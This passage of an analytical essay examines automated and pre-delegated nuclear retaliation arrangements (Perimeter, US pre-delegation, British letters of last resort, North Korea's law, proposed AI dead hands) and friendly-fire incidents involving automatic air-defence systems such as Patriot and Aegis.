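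The sample is small, and almost all the detail comes from American files covering a few years, after Congress and the press had taken an interest. Censors have removed much of what Brown told Carter about the 1980 alarms. The Soviet record is far thinner. One semi-official Russian history places what seems to be Petrov's alarm in July 1983 instead of September, and there are passing references to a Soviet accident in the 1970s in which exercise data appeared as an attack. China, India, Pakistan and the other nuclear states have published almost nothing about their own false alarms.

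False alarms also continued after the publicity ended. GAO testified in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) that NORAD had dealt with the problems behind the earlier false reports but that false events had not stopped. Without newer figures from NORAD, nobody outside the government can say how much the later improvements helped.

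## Retaliation systems built, ordered or proposed

A nuclear attack could kill everyone with the authority to order a response, so governments that want to deter one have to plan for retaliation without their leaders. Their plans show how much of the decision they were willing to give to a machine. Hays describes an "always/never rule" for such plans, which requires nuclear weapons always to work when the President orders their use and never to work without that order. Planning for the leaders' deaths makes these requirements conflict, because anything that lets weapons fire without the leaders also makes a mistaken launch easier.

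### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet Union put Perimeter on combat duty in 1985. Popular accounts call it the Dead Hand and often describe it as a machine that would have fired by itself. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) reports a different description from Valery Yarynich, a colonel in the Soviet rocket forces who helped to perfect the system.

Perimeter was normally kept half-dormant until a high official switched it on in a crisis. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book edited by the Russian arms expert Pavel Podvig, adds that the supreme commander had to authorise this kind of retaliation in advance. He would probably have done so with the same command that brought the forces to full readiness.

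Once switched on, the system monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it found them, it checked whether any communication link to the General Staff's war room still worked. If a link did work and 15 minutes to an hour passed with no further signs of attack, the system shut down, on the assumption that living officials could give any necessary order.

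If the links were dead, launch authority skipped several layers of command and passed immediately to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, who might be a minister sent there during the crisis or a 25-year-old junior officer. Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* quotes David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the system, listing the same three conditions: advance permission, seismic evidence of nuclear strikes, and the loss of all communications.

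If the officers chose to launch, they would fire command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. The rockets would fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, broadcasting the launch order and the codes that unlock the missiles. Missiles in silos could then launch without any action by their crews.

People had therefore answered most of the seven questions before the crisis reached its worst point. Planners had chosen the targets and the scale of the strike. The leader who switched the system on had decided that a nuclear attack would justify retaliation, and had assumed who the attacker would be. Sensors determined whether an attack had happened. The officers could decide only whether to hold back and, within limits, when to launch.

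On Yarynich's account, Perimeter was not strictly a triggered response, because a person had to start the strike. The sensors determined who that person would be and when they could act. Soviet missile crews couldn't normally launch without codes held by the General Staff, and Perimeter released those codes only when its conditions were met.

### How good the evidence is

American intelligence tracked a test of the system on 13 November 1984, but it looked like two routine missile launches 40 minutes apart. Blair (1993) reconstructed the test in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* from interviews with Russians who designed and operated the system and with American officials. The General Staff sent a message from a mock war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow, which ordered the launch of a command rocket from Kapustin Yar in southern Russia. That rocket relayed the order to an intercontinental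 missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to the test range on Kamchatka.

The test is good evidence that the rockets could pass on a launch order, but it provides little evidence about the sensors, the check on communications or the role of the bunker officers. Accounts of those rest on testimony from fewer people than the number of publications suggests. Hoffman wrote in West Hawaii Today (2012), after Yarynich's death, that Yarynich had shared key details with Blair in the early 1990s. Yarynich was also Thompson's main source, though two other former Soviet specialists confirmed to Thompson that the system existed. The chapter in Podvig's book relies mainly on Blair and Yarynich, and according to one of its notes, almost no public information exists about Russian command and control.

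Even these closely related accounts differ in emphasis. Blair wrote that a small team had to be present to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automated. Yarynich insisted, with his own emphasis, that the people in the bunker *can* launch. Both may be describing the same officers turning the same keys. Whether those officers were making a decision depends on whether they were free to refuse, and no published document establishes that.

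### The automatic version

Soviet engineers did design a version without such officers. Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist, told an American interviewer in September 1993 that he and his subordinates had designed a system in which seismic, light and radiation sensors would launch the command rockets if the leaders were dead or out of contact. According to the interview record in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), the head of Surikov's institute and the Communist Party secretary for military industry approved the design. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin.

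Korobushin had told the same interviewer nine months earlier that such a system was in place. He said that light, radioactivity and a pressure wave would set it off, and that "there was no need for anyone to push a button". When asked whether an earthquake could trigger it, he said it was not switched on and would be activated only in a crisis. That same week General Andrian Danilevich, who had advised successive chiefs of the General Staff, told Hines and colleagues that the idea had been too dangerous, because it could cause an accidental nuclear war, and that nobody had put it into practice.

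Historians haven't fully resolved the contradiction. In *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, Burr and Savranskaya (2009) note that several interviewees said the automatic trigger was deployed, and that some Western specialists agree. Still, the evidence that it was rejected seems stronger. Surikov had little reason to invent the story, since it meant admitting that his own design had failed. Korobushin may also have meant only that nobody at the missile silos needed to push a button, which fits the other accounts.

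In the rejected version, according to the chapter in Podvig's book, leaders would have activated the command post, which would then have launched the rockets unless it received an order to stop within a set time. This was meant to guarantee retaliation while letting leaders cancel after a false alarm. But they could cancel only while their communications worked, and either an attack or a technical fault could cut them. The officials who decided on deployment took into account that the process might be impossible to stop.

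The Soviet high command badly wanted assured retaliation but apparently considered and rejected a fully automatic trigger. Yarynich said the command had turned down several such designs before 1985. These officials planned for nuclear war professionally and expected the Americans to strike first. Their refusal is some evidence that people still have something important to decide after a well-designed trigger is armed.

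### Did Perimeter give the leaders more choice?

Yarynich and the former Soviet space official Alexander Zheleznyakov told Thompson that Perimeter was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. Zheleznyakov said it was meant "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists". After the United States stationed Pershing II missiles in West Germany in late 1983, Kremlin planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between a radar warning and impact. A leader who believed he would lose the ability to strike back if he waited would feel pressed to launch on an ambiguous signal. He could instead switch on Perimeter and wait, and if the alarm proved false, nothing would happen.

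This is a good argument, and the threshold rule shows why. The evidence needed for a launch depends partly on *M*, the harm of not responding to a real attack. If nine-tenths of *M* came from the fear of losing the power to retaliate, a system that removed that fear would cut *M* to a tenth, and a leader should demand ten times as much evidence before launching. Waiting also provides more evidence. In Barrett and colleagues' model of false alarms, about 24% would still be unresolved after five minutes but only about 1% after 15.

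Perimeter's sensors also had an easier task than an early-warning satellite, because a nuclear explosion on one's own territory is much harder to misidentify than a distant launch. Neither the Moon, which set off a false alarm in 1960, nor the reflected sunlight that probably set off another in 1983 would have triggered a seismic sensor.

The Soviet forces don't seem to have relied on this extra time. Surikov said that knowledgeable leaders doubted their missiles and communications could survive an attack well enough for them to retaliate, and therefore preferred to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent. Korobushin, who had been responsible for the rocket forces' control systems, denied that anyone on his side would have started a war, but he told Hines and colleagues that the main aim was to launch as soon as the sensors detected an attack. An order took 13 seconds to travel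 from Moscow to every launch site. Perimeter was an addition to these plans.

Yarynich believed that the system had restrained Soviet leaders in the hottest days of the Cold War, but by Thompson's chronology it came into service after some of the most dangerous years had passed. No published evidence shows that a leader ever switched it on so as to delay a decision to launch. The claim that it would have calmed a crisis is plausible, but it comes from people who were proud of the system and has never been tested.

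Moscow didn't tell even its own arms negotiators about Perimeter. Schelling's argument implies that a secret system deters no enemy, but the secrecy is at least consistent with the designers' explanation, since only Soviet leaders had to know about the system to be reassured by it. Yarynich, who thought Perimeter could also deter enemies, told Hoffman that keeping it secret was utter stupidity.

### What the bunker officers could decide

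Perimeter gave the leaders more time by moving the final decision to people with far less information. The officers in the bunker would know that the sensors had detected explosions and that contact with Moscow was lost. They might not know who had attacked, whether the war was still going on, or whether anyone in authority had survived elsewhere. Going by the published accounts, they could either launch the whole planned strike or launch nothing.

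The attacker's identity might have been unclear. Danilevich recalled that in the 1970s the General Staff held three exercises in the Far East for each one in the West because it was worried about China. A seismic sensor can't tell an American warhead from a Chinese one. If an unexpected enemy had attacked, the officers would have had to work that out underground with no working link to headquarters, or trust the assumption about the attacker made when the leader switched the system on.

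Thompson objected that soldiers follow checklists and that any officer in that bunker would launch. Yarynich replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button." His answer suggests that the choice was real, since a man who knew the system as well as anybody couldn't predict his own decision. But it also means that the Soviet Union had made its retaliation, and possibly the lives of hundreds of millions of people, depend on an unpredictable choice by whoever was on shift.

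Yarynich also praised the system for a reason that is harder to accept. "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military," he told Thompson. Each person involved has a partial excuse, because the leader who switches Perimeter on hasn't ordered a strike, and the officer who launches can say that the leader authorised it and the sensors confirmed an attack. Yarynich seems to have meant this as relief from an unbearable burden, but somebody who feels less responsible for a strike may also find it easier to carry out.

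### Perimeter's present state

Perimeter probably still exists. In 2009, Thompson told ABC News, for *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, that it was in place but on lower alert. Podvig described it to Thompson as "just another cog in the machine". Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the Russian rocket forces, said in November 2018 that it was functioning and had even been improved, but he didn't explain what he meant by either. In 2020 President Putin told officials to keep upgrading nuclear command systems however advanced they already were, according to The Moscow Times (2020), but the Kremlin's readout doesn't show what Perimeter itself can do.

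In the same 2018 interview, summarised in Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*, Yesin said that if the United States put missiles in Europe again, Russia would have no choice but to replace its doctrine of retaliation with one of pre-emptive strikes. If Perimeter had the calming effect its designers hoped for, missiles with short flight times shouldn't have worried him so much.

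Russian politicians now use the system's name as a threat. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, alluded to the Dead Hand in an online quarrel with President Trump, who announced the next day that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move closer. Neither man revealed anything about how the system works.

### American pre-delegation

American presidents dealt with the same problem mainly through pre-delegation, which means giving officers authority in advance to use weapons in stated circumstances. In 1956 President Eisenhower allowed air-defence forces to use nuclear weapons against attacking bombers without asking him first. By the end of 1959 he had approved instructions that let senior commanders retaliate if the United States was under attack and there was no time to reach the President or a successor. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) note in *Out of the Loop* that presidents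 from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances.

Blair called this America's own version of the doomsday machine, one that relied more on people and less on equipment. The conditions for retaliating were much like the Soviet ones, signs of nuclear explosions at home and no contact with national leaders, but an American commander judged for himself whether they had been met. Blair also wrote that the military had custody of all the codes needed for an all-out attack. A Soviet bunker officer, by contrast, couldn't act until sensors had detected signs of nuclear explosions. In this respect the Soviet system gave its officers less freedom to start a war by mistake, which is a reason not to assume that people are always safer than machines.

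Standing instructions can leave a human commander with little to decide. Declassified notes of a White House meeting in October 1968 describe instructions for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the President died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. The instructions apparently applied even if the attack was accidental or used only conventional weapons. President Johnson approved changes that allowed a more limited response and no longer treated the two countries as one enemy. The earlier instructions were as crude a way of identifying the attacker as any sensor. Even so, a commander might have hesitated on noticing that China had nothing to do with the attack.

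The United States also built most of the parts for a system like Perimeter. It had command rockets, and seismic and radiation sensors around the world to detect nuclear tests. Thompson writes that the country never combined them into a retaliation system because it feared accidents. Instead, from 1961 to 1990, the Air Force kept a command aircraft in the air at all times, and the US government told the Soviet Union about it. The crew could order a launch if the command posts on the ground were destroyed.

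In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* (2026), Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear policy at the State Department, argues that the difference comes down to trust. He thinks Russia automated part of its command chain because its leaders didn't trust their people to carry out a launch order, whereas American leaders are confident that theirs would obey. That may be part of the reason, but Perimeter as Yarynich described it still relied on whoever was on duty for the last step. It looks more like the work of leaders who feared both an unauthorised launch in peacetime and a failure to launch in war, and used sensors to tell war from peacetime.

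### Launch on warning with prepared targets

Both superpowers also made plans to launch before any warhead landed, while their leaders were still alive. In the United States the President decides, but chooses from options that planners wrote long before. The first comprehensive American plan, SIOP-62, listed 1,043 aim points, of which 706 were in the Soviet Union and the rest in China, Eastern Europe and other communist countries. Burr and Savranskaya report that it contained 16 options. These differed in how much warning the forces would have, and ranged from launching the weapons on alert immediately to launching everything after 28 hours. The President could therefore choose when to attack and how many weapons to use, but had little say over whom to attack.

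The next plan raised the number of possible courses of action to as many as 4,000, far more than a President with a few minutes to decide could compare. In practice, the officers who pick out a handful and describe them would shape the decision. George Lee Butler, the last head of the Strategic Air Command, later told the writer Jonathan Schell that the system was "structured to drive the President invariably toward a decision to launch". Podvig similarly argues that early warning in general leaves so little time that the procedures for assessing the information and making a decision have to be almost automatic.

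The Soviet Union also made this kind of launch depend on sensors. According to the chapter in Podvig's book, the supreme commander could not issue the launch order or the codes until the early-warning system had sent a "missile attack" signal. The signal normally required satellites to detect the launches and radars to confirm them. For a first strike, the General Staff's command post would have had to generate the signal by hand, on the joint orders of the supreme commander and the defence minister, so that no leader could start a war alone.

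A sensor used in this way is a safeguard because it can prevent a launch but can't cause one. But the same signal also pressured the leaders to act. Korobushin said that radar confirmed an attack about 14 minutes before the first impact, which he considered plenty of time even if the leadership took more than 10 minutes to decide. A missile fired from a submarine or from West Germany would have left less time.

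The United States keeps the ability to launch under attack. Its 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* states that the country does not rely on this ability because enough of its forces would survive to respond later.

### Britain's letters of last resort

Britain uses handwritten letters, rather than sensors or triggers, to decide in advance whether to retaliate. Each new prime minister writes to the commanders of the country's four ballistic missile submarines. Each submarine carries its letter in a safe, and the commander opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread. By most accounts, the usual options are to retaliate, not to retaliate, to let the commander decide, or to place the submarine under an ally's command.

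The letters show that a decision made beforehand can be a decision not to strike. A prime minister can privately forbid retaliation while threatening it in public, and an enemy would have no way of knowing.

They also leave a person at the scene to establish the facts. The commander must work out whether Britain has really been destroyed, reportedly by checks that include listening for the BBC, and the submarine can wait for days because nobody knows where it is. Waiting does very little harm, so there is no need to rely on a fast sensor. The weakness is that a prime minister writing the letter in their first days in office can't take account of who attacked or why, except by leaving those questions to the commander.

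| Question | Perimeter, as Yarynich described it | US pre-delegation | US launch on warning | British letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has an attack happened? | Sensors | Commander | Sensors, then officers and the President | Submarine commander |
| Who did it? | Leader, by assumption when switching on | Commander, though the instructions could assume it | President, from sensor data and advice | Submarine commander, if the letter leaves it open |
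| Does it justify force? | Leader, in advance | President, in the instructions | President | Prime minister, in the letter |
| What to hit? | Planners | Planners and commander | Planners, with the President choosing an option | Planners, unless the letter differs |
| How hard? | Planners | Planners and commander | President, within the options | Prime minister or submarine commander |
| When? | Bunker officers, once the sensors allow it | Commander | President, before impact | Submarine commander |
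| Hold back after all? | Bunker officers | Commander | President | Prime minister in the letter, or submarine commander |

In every column of the table, a living person can still decide not to retaliate after an attack appears to have begun, except where a British letter already orders retaliation. Even then, a submarine's crew would have to carry out the order and could refuse.

### North Korea's law

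On 8 September 2022, North Korea's parliament passed a nuclear forces law that seems to remove that possibility. Under the previous law, from 2013, the country could use nuclear weapons only on the final order of its supreme commander. The new law keeps all decisive powers with Kim Jong Un, but its third article makes an exception. If an attack by hostile forces leaves the nuclear command and control system "placed in danger", a nuclear strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately". The strike must follow an operation plan "decided in advance" and destroy the hostile forces, including "the starting point of provocation and the command".

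In September 2023 North Korea's parliament wrote the policy of developing nuclear weapons into the constitution. The amendment didn't repeat the 2022 law's clause about an automatic strike, so that law is still the clause's legal basis.

The condition is much looser than Perimeter's. It doesn't require a nuclear explosion, or even the loss of contact with Kim, and a conventional air raid on a command bunker could meet it. The targets also involve two kinds of response. Planners can list an enemy's headquarters beforehand, but somebody or something would have to find the starting point of an attack at the time, as in a return strike.

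"Automatically" could mean that a machine launches the missiles, or that officers have a standing order to launch without waiting for Kim. The wording suggests a standing order, because no sensor measures whether a command system is "in danger". A person would have to judge that, or engineers would have to substitute something measurable, such as a broken link. The pre-arranged plan also fits a standing order, since officers would need one to act alone. When North Korea rehearsed a nuclear counterattack in April 2024, its state media described an alert going out and units moving to a counterattack posture by set procedures, which sounds like people following orders.

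Leaders have used the word "automatically" loosely before. In 1959 Nikita Khrushchev warned the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fire automatically". Danilevich recalled that even in the 1960s crews needed five or six hours to fuel a missile and attach its warhead, so the rockets could not have fired automatically. Khrushchev meant that nobody should expect him to hesitate. North Korea may be using its law to send much the same message to South Korea, whose plans for answering a nuclear attack include killing the North's leadership.

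A machine is still possible, however. Soviet engineers designed an automatic trigger with early 1980s technology, and North Korea's newer solid-fuel missiles need much less preparation than Khrushchev's did. A dictator who fears his generals may also hesitate to give them standing authority over nuclear weapons. If McGuire is right that distrust of subordinates makes automation attractive, Kim has more reason than most leaders to want it.

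If the law describes a standing order, an officer who saw that a supposed attack was a training accident could disobey and hold back, at great personal risk, but an automatic trigger would leave him no such choice. The law's wording deters equally well in either case, so Pyongyang has little reason to clarify it.

### Proposals for an American "dead hand"

In August 2019 the nuclear strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in the online journal *War on the Rocks* that America needed a dead hand of its own. They wrote that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles could shorten an attack so much that the President might be unable to detect it, decide and send an order before the missiles struck. They suggested a system based on artificial intelligence, with "predetermined response decisions", that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces" within that shorter time.

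Those two phrases are hard to reconcile, because if people have predetermined the response, it's unclear what the system decides. Presumably it decides whether an attack is under way and which of the predetermined responses fits. Approving the responses in advance could improve the choice of targets and scale, but it doesn't help the system judge whether an attack is real.

The comparison with Perimeter is also misleading. Perimeter required nuclear explosions and then a loss of contact with Moscow, and the best argument for it is that it let leaders take their time. The American proposal appears to call for a response before the incoming missiles land, so it would have to act on warnings and would leave people less time to discover a false alarm.

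Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's centre for artificial intelligence, rejected the idea outright within weeks. He said that no one supported bringing AI into the armed forces more strongly than he did, but that nuclear command and control was the one area where he paused. Other critics argued that if missiles on submarines survive any surprise attack, a President who misses the chance to launch on warning can still retaliate, and doesn't need a machine to respond sooner. In effect, the submarines already do for the United States what Yarynich said Perimeter did for the Soviet Union.

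Lowther and McGiffin returned to the proposal in a 2024 article, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. The United States has not adopted it, and official policy still keeps a human in the loop for nuclear use. McGuire thinks that taking people out of the decision would add substantial risk for very little benefit, since the country has already planned extensively for an attack that kills its leaders. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms-control official, said in the same discussion that the United States could have fed its war plan into a computer long ago without any AI, but chose not to because using nuclear weapons is a political decision.

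The argument from submarines could weaken, though. McGuire said he was "profoundly worried" that AI would eventually pick out submarines from faint signals in the ocean, and that the United States couldn't count on hiding them even for the next five to ten years. Vaddi doubted that this was close. If McGuire is right, launching on warning will become more tempting, and so will building a machine that can do it. But losing the ability to hide submarines would not make warnings more reliable, so a faster trigger would launch on false warnings as often as before.

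## Automatic defences, mines and return fire in use

No country has used a nuclear retaliation system in war, but armed forces have used smaller triggered weapons for decades, and some have hit the wrong target. That risk depends largely on how the weapon finds its target. A ship's gun shoots at the object flying towards it, a radar-homing missile flies to the source of a signal, and a mine explodes under whoever steps on it.

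### Guns that shoot at missiles

The US Navy's Phalanx gun has been in service since 1980. Its radar detects objects approaching the ship, and its computer uses their speed and course to work out whether they could hit it. In automatic mode, the gun then opens fire, tracks its own bullets and corrects its aim. It has no equipment for asking an aircraft to identify itself. National Security Journal's *The U.S. Navy's Last Line of Defense Is an Autonomous Gun* describes a Phalanx destroying a Houthi missile that had come within a mile of an American destroyer in the Red Sea. A missile flying a little below the speed of sound covers a mile in about five seconds.

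On land, soldiers use a version of the same gun against mortar rounds. According to Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS*, once sensors detect a round, the system sounds an alarm for exposed soldiers, predicts the round's path, ranks the targets and directs the gun. Vehicle protection systems such as Russia's Arena have even less time. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres away arrives in about half a second, so nobody can approve or veto the response. The system destroys the grenade with a burst of fragments, and the main danger is to infantry beside the vehicle. A commander can foresee that danger and keep soldiers away while the system is on.

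In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing such defences. They add that armed forces had used these weapons narrowly, against objects and to protect occupied bases and vehicles. The supervisors are on the spot and can physically switch the weapon off, so they can prevent a second mistaken shot, though perhaps not the first.

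Even some opponents of autonomous weapons accept these defences. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigns for a ban, puts them in a separate category of weapons that "sense and react to military objects". He considers them tolerable if they stay in a fixed place, such as a ship's deck, and fire only at inanimate objects, in surroundings with little clutter and few civilians. The crew must also switch them on only for a short time, when a threat appears.

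These conditions matter because supervision adds so little control. Sharkey and Brehm (2014) observe in *Losing control of our humanity* that such systems detect, evaluate and respond within seconds, so operators can hardly control them except by switching them on and off. They also call it unacceptable for a program to select a target and give a person only a short time to veto the attack, which is how a supervised interceptor works. If people keep the choice in missile defence, they do so mainly by deciding when and where to arm the weapon. That decision gives them fairly good control over what it attacks, provided that nearly everything approaching fast is a missile.

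Israel's Iron Dome goes further by automating some decisions not to fire. It calculates where each rocket will land and normally does not fire at those heading for open ground. Planners could set this rule in advance because there are few reasons to let a rocket through, and the main one, that it is heading for open ground, can be determined by radar.

Friendly ships and aircraft are harder to plan for. In February 1991, during an Iraqi missile attack in the Persian Gulf, the battleship Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metallic strips meant to confuse a missile's radar. By the official account, the Phalanx on the nearby frigate Jarrett was in an automatic mode, locked on to the chaff and fired. Four rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody died. In a 1996 exercise, an officer on the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri ordered its Phalanx to fire at a practice target, but the gun locked on to the American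 aircraft towing the target and shot it down. Investigators found that the officer had given the order too early, while the aircraft was still within the gun's range.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot, an American system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles, meets fewer of Sharkey's conditions. In semi-automatic mode an operator must approve each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, traces the automatic mode's history. Engineers adapted it from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles designed to intercept them at the edge of space, where there is little to confuse with a warhead. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among aircraft. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but came to trust it after using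 it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

On the night of 22–23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Bode and Watts (2021) set out the British Ministry of Defence's findings in *Meaning-less Human Control*. The classification rule covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, though it could have been limited to those Iraq was known to have. The jet did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, and investigators thought its transponder had probably lost power.

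Bode and Watts write that American forces used Patriot in automatic mode in this war, but the British findings describe the crew as launching the missile, so a person seems to have approved the shot. The officer who made the call was a 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training. But the crew had only about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. Their battery was also working "autonomously", meaning here without its normal links to other units, so they had little else to check the system's classification against.

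Commanders then ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that somebody could check again before any shot. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. A tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, so the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 in the area instead, and the interceptor killed the pilot.

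This case is a serious problem for the claim that people make their choice when they arm the system. The director armed it without realising, and the order meant to preserve a human decision removed it. Nobody chose the F/A-18 as a target either, since the radar had shown something else and the missile attacked the aircraft when it found it. An Army board still recommended reprimanding the director for failing to stop the engagement. As with the Brineys' spring gun, people can be held responsible for a shot that nobody decided on. Hawley thought the recommendation unfair because the crews in both cases had done what the Army trained them to do.

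The two shootdowns made up 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements in that campaign. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that crews learned to trust the software. It also found that the identification equipment had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The board said coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, giving the batteries millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. With three million chances, even an error rate of one in a million would produce about three mistakes. Iraq fired few ballistic missiles, so the trigger was operating where real attacks were rare.

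A wider target profile makes this worse, but a narrower one might miss a missile that flies slightly slower or at an odd angle. After the second shootdown, the Air Force instead barred the batteries from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. In Hawley's view, this took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive before anyone could get permission.

### Two airliners and the people who fired

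Mistaken attacks can still happen when a person, rather than an automatic mode, decides to fire. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar. His crew had told him it was an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

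The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing. The Pentagon's investigation found that Aegis had performed as designed, although the design may have contributed to the mistake. The system had automatically changed the airliner's track number, and the old number now belonged to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number would have seen a plane descending. The frigate Sides received the same radar data, but its captain held fire because the aircraft hadn't behaved like a warplane.

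Rogers had reason to fear waiting. A year earlier, the captain of the frigate Stark had decided not to fire at an approaching Iraqi jet, and the jet's missiles killed 37 of his crew. The Navy then gave commanders more freedom to shoot first.

A defender of triggered responses can fairly cite the Vincennes, because the crew got the airliner's altitude wrong even though the ship's system had it right. Under a rule that required a descending path, the ship would not have fired. But under a rule to fire on any aircraft that approached from that airport and didn't respond to radio warnings, the ship would still have killed the passengers, since the airline's pilots probably weren't listening on the channels it was using.

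People were also in charge of the Iranian battery that shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 on 8 January 2020, minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had attacked bases housing American troops in Iraq a few hours earlier, and the air-defence network had warned its crews several times that cruise missiles were on the way. According to the Iranian commander, the operator of the Tor-M1 missile system mistook the airliner for one, tried to ask for permission to fire but couldn't get through, and had about ten seconds to interpret what he saw. Iran's investigators later said that the crew had moved the unit and failed to realign it, so the airliner appeared to be coming from another direction. Canada, which lost many citizens, considered their report incomplete.

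Whether a machine would have fired on the airliner depends on its settings. According to one description that Bode and Watts cite, the Tor in automatic mode targets every object it doesn't recognise as friendly, which would have led it to shoot down the flight. Bode and Watts think the crew was probably using manual mode, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software would not have confused them. A system that required a superior's approval would also have held fire, since the approval never came.

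The crews in the Tornado and flight 752 cases lacked full information about the air traffic around them. The crew that shot down Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people, most likely did too. Their launcher was operating without the command vehicle and large radar that normally accompany it. A person can correct a machine's mistake only with information the machine doesn't have, and these crews had very little of it.

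### How the operator's job shrank

Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air-defence systems to see what automation had left for people to do. They conclude that operators have gone from actively controlling the weapons to passively supervising them, in roles that are "minimal but impossibly complex". An Army general described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Operators have nothing to do for most of a shift, but when the machine makes a mistake they must understand the situation almost at once.

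| Situation | Time | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Several close-in defences, including Goalkeeper and Pantsir-S1 | About 6 seconds | Detection to firing, in automatic mode |
| Tor-M1 | As little as 8 seconds | Identification to launch |
| S-400 | 9 to 10 seconds | System response time |
| Patriot crew and the Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute | Time to decide |
| Vincennes and flight 655, 1988 | About 4 minutes | First radar contact to the decision to fire |

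In six seconds, a supervisor can press a button but can hardly learn anything new, so they can use a veto sensibly only if they already know something relevant, such as that a friendly jet is due. The last two rows show that more time doesn't guarantee a better decision. The crew of the Vincennes had four minutes, and in that time they became more confident in a false belief. Four minutes is slightly longer than Barrett and colleagues estimated an American president might have to respond to submarine-launched missiles under a one-sensor rule.

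Bode and Watts argue that governments have come to treat this reduced role as normal without openly agreeing to it. They want operators to understand how a system picks targets, to know what is happening around it, and to be able to question its output. Official language can hide how far practice falls short of this. They quote a British minister who told the House of Lords in 2014 that, even for Phalanx, "a human is required to authorise weapons release". This might mean approving each burst of fire or only switching the gun to automatic.

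Their evidence for a general trend is weaker than their evidence about particular accidents. Many of the technical details come from manufacturers' brochures and the press, and they chose their case studies because something had gone wrong. Still, Hawley came to similar conclusions from inside the Army. In his experience, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. The Army now teaches crews to question the system's classifications, but he reported in 2017 that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests when events did not go as expected.

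Hawley doesn't want to abolish automatic modes, however. A crew that trusts the machine too much can kill a friendly pilot, but if dozens of missiles arrive together, a crew that insists on checking each one may let some through and lose the ship or the base.

### Mistakes since 2024

In February 2024 the German frigate Hessen, on patrol in the Red Sea, fired two missiles at an American Reaper drone that it had failed to identify. Both missiles malfunctioned, so the drone survived. On 22 December that year, the American cruiser Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman after a Houthi attack. The first jet's crew ejected just before a missile hit it, and a second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet.

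The crew of the Gettysburg had mistaken the jets for Houthi anti-ship missiles. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which summarises the Navy's investigation, reports that the two jets were labelled "unknown" and that the cruiser's crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed. The data link that shares aircraft positions had been down for about three hours that evening. After somebody on the radio said "Stop shooting at us," almost five minutes passed without the battle watch captain ordering a ceasefire.

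The equipment for telling friend from foe had also been failing, and the sailors on duty didn't know it, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. A Navy officer told reporters that the identification software had faults across the fleet, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting problems in the Aegis system. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land.

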